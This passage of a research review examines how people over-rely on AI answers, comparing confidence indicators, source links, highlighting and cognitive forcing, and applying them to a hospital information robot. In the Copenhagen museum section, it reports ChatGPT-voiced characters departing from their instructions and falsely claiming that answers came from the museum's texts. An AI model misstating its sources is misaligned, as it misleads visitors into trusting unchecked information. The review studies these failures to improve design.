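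People using the language model took about half as long as those using the search engine, and both groups were right more than 90% of the time on the four easy choices. The fifth choice involved a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong, and accuracy was 93% with the search engine and 47% with the model. Of the 51 people who used the model, 27 got a wrong reply and all 27 chose the wrong car, an over-reliance rate of 100%. Most of those who got a wrong reply to a single question had pasted in the task's wording, while those who got a right one had tended to rephrase it. The search engine and model groups still rated their tools as equally reliable.

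The second experiment, with 120 people, compared plain replies with two kinds of highlighting. Both coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and one also coloured the others green. The researchers had to use GPT-3, an even older model, because OpenAI did not make these probabilities available for GPT-3.5. On the hard choice, accuracy was 26% with plain replies, 53% with red only and 58% with red and green. Highlighting made no clear difference on the two easy choices, so it seems to reduce over-reliance without making people reject right answers.

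Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one each person asked about the hard choice. This design meant that red highlighting tended to appear where the model was wrong, and anyone who asked again got the right figures. Many people who saw the highlighting did ask again, while hardly anyone who saw plain replies did.

Bo and colleagues also coloured words by the model's probabilities, but they did not arrange for the colours to match the errors, and their participants could not ask again. A model can assign low probability to the wording of a true sentence and high probability to a false one. The two results are therefore compatible. People will act on a highlight that marks a likely error if they can easily check it, but producing highlights that accurate is the harder problem.

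### When the indicator itself is wrong

A factuality indicator, such as a confidence label or a list of sources, shows users how likely an answer is to be true. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) gives the best evidence on misleading indicators. In June 2025, the researchers showed 5,151 American users of AI a screenshot of a chatbot's reply about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The reply was either right or wrong, and the wrong reply about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Most people also saw a signal of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a phrase, and its level did not depend on whether the reply was right.

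People rated replies with a high-confidence signal as more accurate than those with a low-confidence one, at 3.77 versus 3.62 out of five. The difference was about the same for right and wrong replies, so an incorrect signal makes wrong replies seem more accurate and right ones less accurate. The effect was small, but people were also poor at telling right replies from wrong ones unaided. Right replies also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the signal changed ratings about as much as whether the reply was right.

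The researchers then revealed whether the reply was right. When it was wrong, trust fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence signal, and Warren and colleagues recommend cautious indicators partly for this reason. However, the error affected trust much more than the label did. Trust rose by about 0.45 points when the reply was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong, while the difference in trust between high- and low-confidence signals across all replies was only about 0.15 points. Trusting the agent less afterwards also does little to help a visitor who has already acted on a wrong answer.

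The experiment measured opinions of a screenshot, so it can't show how many people would have taken the wrong dose. Because the participants had nothing to decide, they may also have paid less attention to the signals than a patient would.

People can misread even an accurate confidence indicator. In interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29, some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the reply that was correct, or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already done the checking, so she wouldn't need to, a reading that would encourage the over-reliance the indicator is supposed to prevent.

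Links can also mislead people. Earlier research cited by Kim and colleagues found that AI search services often gave inaccurate sources, and people who treat any link as proof would believe those answers. None of the experiments described here tested a link to an irrelevant page or a green highlight on a false number, so a service should test both before relying on either feature.

### Making people think first

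The first question in the judge-advisor design is one form of cognitive forcing. Other forms delay the advice or hide it until people ask for it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or pause before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting AI suggestions on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient that had the most carbohydrate. The suggestions came from a simulated AI, not a language model, and were right three times in four. In the first version, people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion. In the third, they decided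 before seeing the suggestion and could then change their minds. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once.

When the AI picked out the wrong ingredient, people agreed with it 64% of the time in the comparison designs and 48% with forcing. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, compared with 49% among people who answered the same questions without any AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, agreement with wrong suggestions fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly from one another.

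Forcing people to think also seems to have reduced their acceptance of right suggestions. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing helped on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, it must have hurt on the rest. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. With an agent that is right nine times in ten, a 16-point fall in accepted errors and a five-point fall in accepted right answers would mean 16 fewer errors and about 45 more missed right answers per 1,000 questions. Forcing would then be worthwhile if an error is at least about three times as bad as a missed right answer.

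Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy hard thinking. Bo and colleagues tested leaving out a language model's answer, which works partly by forcing. This reduced over-reliance but clearly led to fewer right answers.

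Forcing also takes more effort from users. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with GPT-4o and six kinds of obstacle. One made users draft their own reply before the model answered, and another showed the answer only while they held down four keys. All six increased users' workload and the time they spent on the tasks. The tasks contained no planted errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra effort would have helped anyone avoid mistakes. Chen and Gero dropped the idea of a long wait because it seemed punitive in a short exchange, and visitors might also find a 30-second pause at a kiosk punitive.

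It is unclear how much forcing designs reduce liking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes the most effective forcing designs of 2021 as often frustrating or cumbersome. On average, people in the study by Buçinca and colleagues found the forcing designs more complex, but the drops in trust and liking were small and not significant. The people who liked the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose a design by satisfaction scores could easily choose the less safe one.

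### The features compared

All the experiments in the table used written or on-screen answers, so the results may not carry over to an agent that only speaks. The newest model named in the table is GPT-4o from 2024, and more recent models may make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to spot. "Points" are percentage points, and changes are relative to the same answer without the feature unless the table says otherwise.

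| Feature | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Study | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Acceptance up 5 points | Acceptance up 11 points | Kim and colleagues; ChatGPT and Perplexity, 2024 | Text |
| Source links without an explanation | Down 10 points | Up 6 points | Kim and colleagues | Text |
| Source links added to an explanation | Down 6 points | Little change | Kim and colleagues | Text |
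| Contradiction inside the explanation | 14 points lower than for consistent explanations | Not tested | Kim and colleagues | Text |
| Warning after each answer | Down 12 points on logic, 8 on estimates | Up 5 points on logic, down 6 on estimates; neither significant | Bo and colleagues; GPT-4o, 2024 | Text |
| Highlighting by the model's probabilities | Down 18 points on logic, 3 on estimates | Down 14 points on logic, no change on estimates | Bo and colleagues | Text |
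| Highlighting set up to match the errors | Wrong choices down from 74% to 42–47% | No clear change | Spatharioti and colleagues; GPT-3 | Text |
| High-confidence signal instead of a low one | Rated more accurate, by about 0.15 out of 5 | Rated more accurate by a similar amount | Warren and colleagues; prepared replies, 2025 | Text (screenshots; ratings only) |
| Missing answer | Down 19 points on logic, 16 on estimates | Down 8 points on logic, 35 on estimates | Bo and colleagues | Text |
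| Waiting, clicking or deciding first | Down 16 points on one measure, 4 on a stricter one | Down about 5 points (estimated from averages) | Buçinca and colleagues; simulated AI, 2021 | Text and pictures |

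## Which designs suit visitors who ask an embodied agent for information?

A woman comes into a hospital lobby with her eight-year-old son. She wants to know whether the eye clinic is open, which floor it is on, and whether she can claim back her bus fare. She decides to ask a robot with a screen on its chest that stands by the lifts.

The hospital has already made a design choice for every step of that conversation. Researchers have tried many of the options with robots and avatars in public places but did not record whether people accepted wrong answers, so the evidence on acceptance has to come from the text experiments.

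### The greeting

A robot should tell visitors that it is a machine before they ask it anything. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. The information must be clear, come no later than the first interaction, and meet accessibility requirements. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the article as the EU amended it in July 2026.

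The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. The July amendment deferred only certain obligations in Article 50, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), a law firm's overview. It deferred the requirement for machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images and sound, among others. Under the provisional deal, generative systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), a guide from May. That delay doesn't affect the duty to tell the woman what she is talking to.

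The hospital itself may be the provider. According to the law firm bpv Grigorescu, the Act's definition includes a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, lists voice assistants and avatars among the systems covered. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* describes the exception for obvious cases as limited, so a hospital might not be able to rely on its robot looking like a machine. The robot's body doesn't show whether a program or a member of staff with a microphone is choosing the words. If the robot also reads emotions from visitors' faces, the hospital must tell them that too.

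Article 50 does not require anyone to say how often the system is wrong, and telling visitors that the agent is an AI may do nothing to reduce over-reliance. In the study by Amiot and colleagues, people yielded more readily to a supposed chatbot than to a supposed human. The hospital should still tell visitors that the agent is an AI, because they are entitled to know, but it should also warn them how often the agent is wrong.

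It should also keep the warning separate from any praise. London Museum runs a text chatbot called Clio on its website. In *London Museum's Conversational Search*, Thomas includes a picture of the chat window, which carries the line "Experiment powered by AI using trusted data from London Museum". The word "trusted" undermines most of the caution that "Experiment" encourages.

The disclosure should also be short. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a three-day trial in a large working church in the United Kingdom that is also a visitor attraction. A Furhat robot head asked visitors survey questions and answered theirs about the church's history. The researchers put a large sign beside it explaining what data they were collecting. Some people stood in front of the robot to read the sign and then left without speaking to it, and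 others saw the spot was taken and didn't wait. Blair and colleagues think they made the wording too complex. The hospital's robot could say, and show on its screen, "I'm a computer program, I sometimes get things wrong, and the staff desk is behind you." No study described here has tried such a sentence.

Blair and colleagues gave their robot an openly robotic face, but they had no human-looking version to compare it with. In *‘Chattable’ Avatars*, by contrast, Jiang, Qin and Finnegan at Cardiff University built a realistic animated figure of an eighteenth-century master of ceremonies. Heritage professionals chose his clothes, accent and backdrop, and the researchers link these choices to the authority visitors see in the institution. That authority comes from the curators' research, but the avatar also gives it to anything a language model makes up.

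Tone seems to matter more than photographs and names, so a modest face may do little to protect visitors from over-reliance, and the hospital should put more effort into keeping the script plain. A small, plain robot can also go unnoticed, as it did by many people in the church.

### The question

When a woman asks a robot whether the eye clinic is open, the robot may mishear her, a mistake that typing mostly avoids. If it then gives a correct answer about the wrong clinic, it misleads her just as a false answer would, but an expert who checks only the robot's transcript would mark the answer as right.

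In the church, visitors mistook the separate microphone for a button and tapped it or picked it up, which added noise and made it harder for the software to isolate the speaker's voice. Blair and colleagues recommend fixing the microphone down, labelling it, and adding a tablet that shows what the robot heard. If the woman sees "Is the hygiene clinic open?" on the screen, she can correct it before she acts on the answer.

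Szabó, Visuri and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation*, describe a Finnish experiment in which 24 people, mostly students and university staff, asked for directions from Pepper, the robot from the Drexel experiment, or from a smartwatch. Pepper showed the conversation on its chest screen. Several people complained about the speech recognition, and three said the on-screen text was helpful.

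Szabó and colleagues also limited what people could talk about to greetings, directions and the switch between devices. They took this limit from Nancie Gunson and colleagues, who advised that assistants in public buildings should keep to the task, offer small talk only on request, and avoid personal topics that people don't want to discuss in public.

An agent that limits conversation to certain topics needs a polite way to enforce the limit. The church robot was set to end the conversation if visitors kept straying from the subject. When it did this to one group, a member responded with a sexist insult. The robot's voice sounded female, and Blair and colleagues note that people often abuse conversational systems in sexist ways. Suggesting a question the robot could answer, or directing the visitors to a person, might have gone better than ending the conversation.

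### The answer

A hospital could give its robot only the hospital's own documents and tell it to admit when they don't contain the answer. The closest thing to a test of this design took place at the Workers Museum in Copenhagen, where Engstrøm and Løvlie used ChatGPT to give voices to mannequins of striking workers. Ten people spoke to the mannequins while a researcher typed their questions into ChatGPT and played back the replies. Eight were 12 to 28 years old, and two worked in the museum's education team.

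All three characters had the museum's texts, but they handled questions outside those texts differently. "Lars" gave a stock reply that he knew nothing about the subject and would prefer another question. "Jørgen" steered the conversation back to a subject in the texts. "Erik" had no instructions for such cases. Most testers preferred Erik, including the two museum employees, who had worried about misinformation beforehand. Lars frustrated people because he couldn't say what he liked to eat or whether he had a pet.

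Engstrøm and Løvlie found no factual errors in the replies to 108 questions. Even if they caught every mistake, a test this small can't rule out a true error rate of up to about 3%. The characters did depart from their instructions ten times, and in several sessions they claimed that information came from the museum's texts when it didn't. These false claims about sources are the most worrying result for a public service, because they give visitors a reason to stop checking.

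In a second round, three 14-year-old girls talked to "Mads", whose answers drew on a novel, and "Jens", whose answers drew on factual articles. They generally couldn't say how the two differed, partly because Jens also made up personal details. Engstrøm and Løvlie suggest that museums could make use of this by presenting such characters as fiction, or by making them openly unreliable so that visitors argue with them. Their students made a similar character for the National Museum of Denmark, a Viking sorceress who tells fortunes. Such a character suits an exhibition but shouldn't also give practical information such as closing times, because visitors would have to guess which of her statements were part of the act.

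The testers' dislike of Lars may matter less in a hospital. Few people at an information desk ask the clerk personal questions, such as whether they have pets, and answering "I don't know" to those questions does them no harm. A refusal does more harm when it leaves a real question unanswered, so the hospital's robot should tell people whom to ask, rather than telling them to ask it something else, as Lars did.

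Limiting an agent to trusted documents doesn't make its answers right. Thomas (2025), in *Introducing our conversational search agent*, gives unusually specific warnings about Clio, which draws only on London Museum's own data. Clio may simplify or round dates, titles and materials, its data may be incomplete, and it can answer the same question differently on different occasions. For the museum's policies, she advises people to use the ordinary search and read the document, because a chatbot paraphrases. She also writes that using only the museum's data ensures the answers are "always credible", which is hard to reconcile with rounded dates.

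During testing, the museum also found that Clio treated a name written surname first and the same name written surname last as two different people. The team plans to add a structured list of people to the next version. A hospital has the same problem if one document says "eye clinic" and another says "ophthalmology outpatients". Opening hours and floor numbers are best read out word for word from a single list that staff keep up to date, leaving the language model to work out which entry the visitor wants.

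While the robot speaks, its screen should show the source of the answer. In the text experiments, source links helped, but most people never opened them. The hospital can have the robot's screen display the entry itself with its date, such as "Eye clinic: fifth floor, open until 6 pm, updated 3 October", so visitors don't have to click. Given what the characters in Copenhagen claimed, the software should take this text from the record it retrieved, never from what the model generates about its sources.

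An early prototype of Clio listed its sources under the answer. Thomas explains that the launched version shows related pages there instead, and that users who want links in the answer may have to ask for them. This is a subtler mistake, because a related page might not contain the claim the user wants to check. *'Innovation under the bonnet'* (Hardaker, 2025) quotes Thomas as saying that anyone who wants the full story still has to visit the actual page.

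Blair and colleagues note that Pepper's manufacturer tried hard to persuade developers not to rely on the robot's tablet, and they agree that the tablet shouldn't become the main way of using a robot. They may be right about conversation, but the tablet is probably more useful than the rest of the robot for catching errors.

### Doubt

A field study in Sydney suggests that a hospital robot could tell visitors when two documents disagree about a clinic's floor without losing their trust. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put what looked like a delivery robot on their campus for 15.5 hours, steered it by remote control, and stopped it at a puddle full of leaves. A pair of lenses on the robot flipped open. People who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help, and most helpers told the robot to go ahead.

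Passers-by helped the robot 29 times, and the researchers interviewed people from 24 of those encounters. Ten reported more trust in the robot, six said its uncertainty made no significant difference to their trust, and one trusted it less. Some thought a robot that noticed its own doubt must be intelligent, and others believed it was learning from them or liked having a say in what it did, but none of these is a reason to think its statements are accurate.

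The helpers were also in the opposite position to the woman in the lobby. They could see the puddle, knew better than the robot, and faced no consequences if it was wrong. They were not typical of passers-by either. Based on the researchers' foot traffic counts, roughly 13,000 people walked past during the study.

Experiments on robots that admit errors leave the same gap. Natarajan and Gombolay's maths quiz, in which some robots apologised, recorded only trust ratings. Yu and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people significantly preferred a robot that made mistakes to a flawless one, but people can like such a robot and still follow its wrong directions. An apology helps later visitors only if someone also corrects the robot's information.

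More trust can cancel the benefit of admitting doubt. Suppose a robot gets ten answers in 100 wrong and visitors accept 60% of wrong answers, so it misleads six people. Now suppose it says "I don't know, please ask at the desk" in some of those ten cases, and visitors, impressed by its honesty, accept 80% of the remaining wrong answers. If it admits doubt in only two cases, it still misleads about six people.

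| | Wrong answers still given | Over-reliance rate | Visitors misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never admits doubt | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Admits doubt in four of the ten cases | 6 | 80% | about 5 |
| Admits doubt in two of the ten cases | 8 | 80% | about 6.4 |

If the robot catches four of its ten errors, it misleads fewer people than a robot that never admits doubt, even though its over-reliance rate is higher. If it catches only two, it misleads slightly more people. With eight errors remaining, it does worse whenever visitors accept more than 75% of them. A hospital testing such a feature should therefore measure both the number of misled visitors per 100 questions and the over-reliance rate.

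Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as a friendly voice or a pleasant face, which don't help visitors tell right answers from wrong ones. A design that raises trust reduces over-reliance only if it also removes errors or helps visitors see which answers are doubtful.

### The next action

Whether the woman can claim her bus fare probably depends on her circumstances. A wrong "no" could cost her money on every visit, while asking at the desk takes a few minutes. The robot should send questions about eligibility to a person, however confident the model is.

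Jiang and colleagues propose a similar design for heritage sites, using the avatar mainly to entertain visitors and nudging them towards human volunteers and factual sources. The idea came from a one-day workshop at the Bath Assembly Rooms with 12 people (the three researchers, two other academics, two curators, two governance and strategy staff, and three volunteers). One volunteer asked whether visitors could be sure they were "hearing facts", and some participants were sceptical about replacing volunteers with machines. No visitors took part, so the workshop can't show whether they would follow the nudge. A hospital that tries this design also needs someone at the desk, or at least a telephone number for the hours when nobody is there.

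For directions, the robot could pass the conversation to the visitor's own device. Szabó and colleagues tested this with their 24 participants, who each followed three routes marked by coloured shapes on the walls. They used only Pepper, which stayed in place, on one route and only the watch on another. On the third, they started with Pepper and asked it to continue on the watch.

| | Robot only | Watch only | Robot, then watch |
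|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 0 | 17 | 7 |
| Strayed and had to turn back | 62.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Average time (seconds) | 141 | 158 | 193 |

Using the robot alone took significantly more mental effort than using either version with a watch. Trust, errors and time did not differ significantly, so Szabó and colleagues conclude that the hand-off does not worsen performance. That conclusion is too strong, because the study had only 24 people and the slowest and fastest versions differed by 52 seconds on average. The reported times are also inconsistent, since the overall average given in the text, 146 seconds, is lower than the averages for the three versions imply. Straying does not show over-reliance, because people may have misread correct directions.

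How participants used the text is more useful. When they had only the robot, some memorised part of the route, walked on, and came back to read the next part. A visitor with written directions on her phone can compare them with the signs as she goes. The hospital could also send her a correction if staff spotted a mistake and she had agreed to receive messages. And a phone gives her some privacy for questions she would rather not ask in a crowded lobby.

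When a visitor is transferred from the robot to another device, her question has to be transferred too. One participant found it annoying to repeat the request on the watch, and two reported that the system had lost their location or destination. Staff who take over should also see what the visitor asked and what the robot told her, so that they can correct any mistakes.

Some participants felt more connected to the AI after the switch, and one called it "teleporting". Szabó and colleagues observe that designers could use this to make people rely on the AI more, but a hospital would want that only if the directions were nearly always right.

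### Visitors who read little, speak another language, have a disability or bring children

A screen that shows the source helps only people who can read it, and researchers easily write text that is too hard for their audience, as they did with the church's sign. For someone who reads little, the robot can read the entry aloud, show a map or a picture of the right door, and print a slip to show to staff. Three participants in the Finnish study, all able readers, also asked for visual directions.

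Supporting several languages creates a similar problem. The church robot could converse in six, including Mandarin. Clio is trained to search only in English, and Thomas says the museum can't guarantee the quality of its answers in other languages. MuseumNext's *Bringing a Museum Collection to Life with Conversational AI*, a promotional case study, describes a talking poster at the London Transport Museum that handles 60 languages. Supporting more languages lets more visitors use the robot, but if it answers in Polish and shows an English document, a visitor who reads only Polish can't check the answer. The hospital should translate the entries for its most common questions in advance, have a person check them, and offer an interpreter for the rest.

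There is even less research on disability. Szabó and colleagues required normal or corrected vision and unimpaired speech, hearing and mobility, which excluded many of the people a hospital serves. Even so, one participant disliked having to bend down to a child-sized robot, and three found the speech too fast. A deaf visitor needs the text, a blind visitor needs to hear the source as well as the answer, and a wheelchair user needs the screen at the right height. Bad directions are also a bigger problem for wheelchair users, so the robot should give them only step-free routes that staff have checked.

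Children will use the robot whether or not it is meant for them. In the church, both children and adults touched its face and head, which can damage the motors. The workshop in Bath listed age-appropriate replies as a challenge. According to TrustArc, a compliance company, disclosures under the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 should give special consideration to children and vulnerable people. A sentence like "I'm a computer, and I make mistakes" would suit the eight-year-old and his mother equally well. If he asks for directions, the robot should display them where his mother can see them too.

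### How well the evidence supports each choice

The grades refer to the measure that matters here, the share of wrong answers people accept. "Ratings only" covers preferences, comments and questionnaires.

| Design choice | What researchers found | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Say that it is a machine | Required in the EU; people changed answers more often for a supposed chatbot, but the study didn't separate wrong advice from right | Untested |
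| Plain rather than warm tone | Odds of agreeing with a wrong answer roughly doubled with a warm chatbot | Tested on acceptance, in text |
| Modest appearance | No clear effect of photographs and names | Tested on acceptance, in text; untested for robots |
| Display the question as heard | Suggested by Blair and colleagues; some people praised on-screen text | Ratings only |
| Keep to the institution's content, and say "I don't know" | Most testers in Copenhagen preferred the character without these limits | Ratings only |
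| Show the source during the answer | Links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 6 to 10 points | Tested on acceptance, in text; untested with speech |
| Express doubt about an answer | Hedges lowered acceptance in text; ten of 24 interviews about the Sydney robot reported more trust | Tested on acceptance, in text; ratings only for robots |
| Admit errors afterwards | People preferred a robot that made mistakes; trust surveys | Ratings only |
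| Pass the visitor to staff | Proposed by Jiang and colleagues | Untested |
| Pass the visitor to her own device | 17 of 24 preferred the watch alone; no significant difference in trust or straying | Ratings and navigation errors only |
| Pictures, checked translations and step-free routes | Requests from a few participants | Untested |
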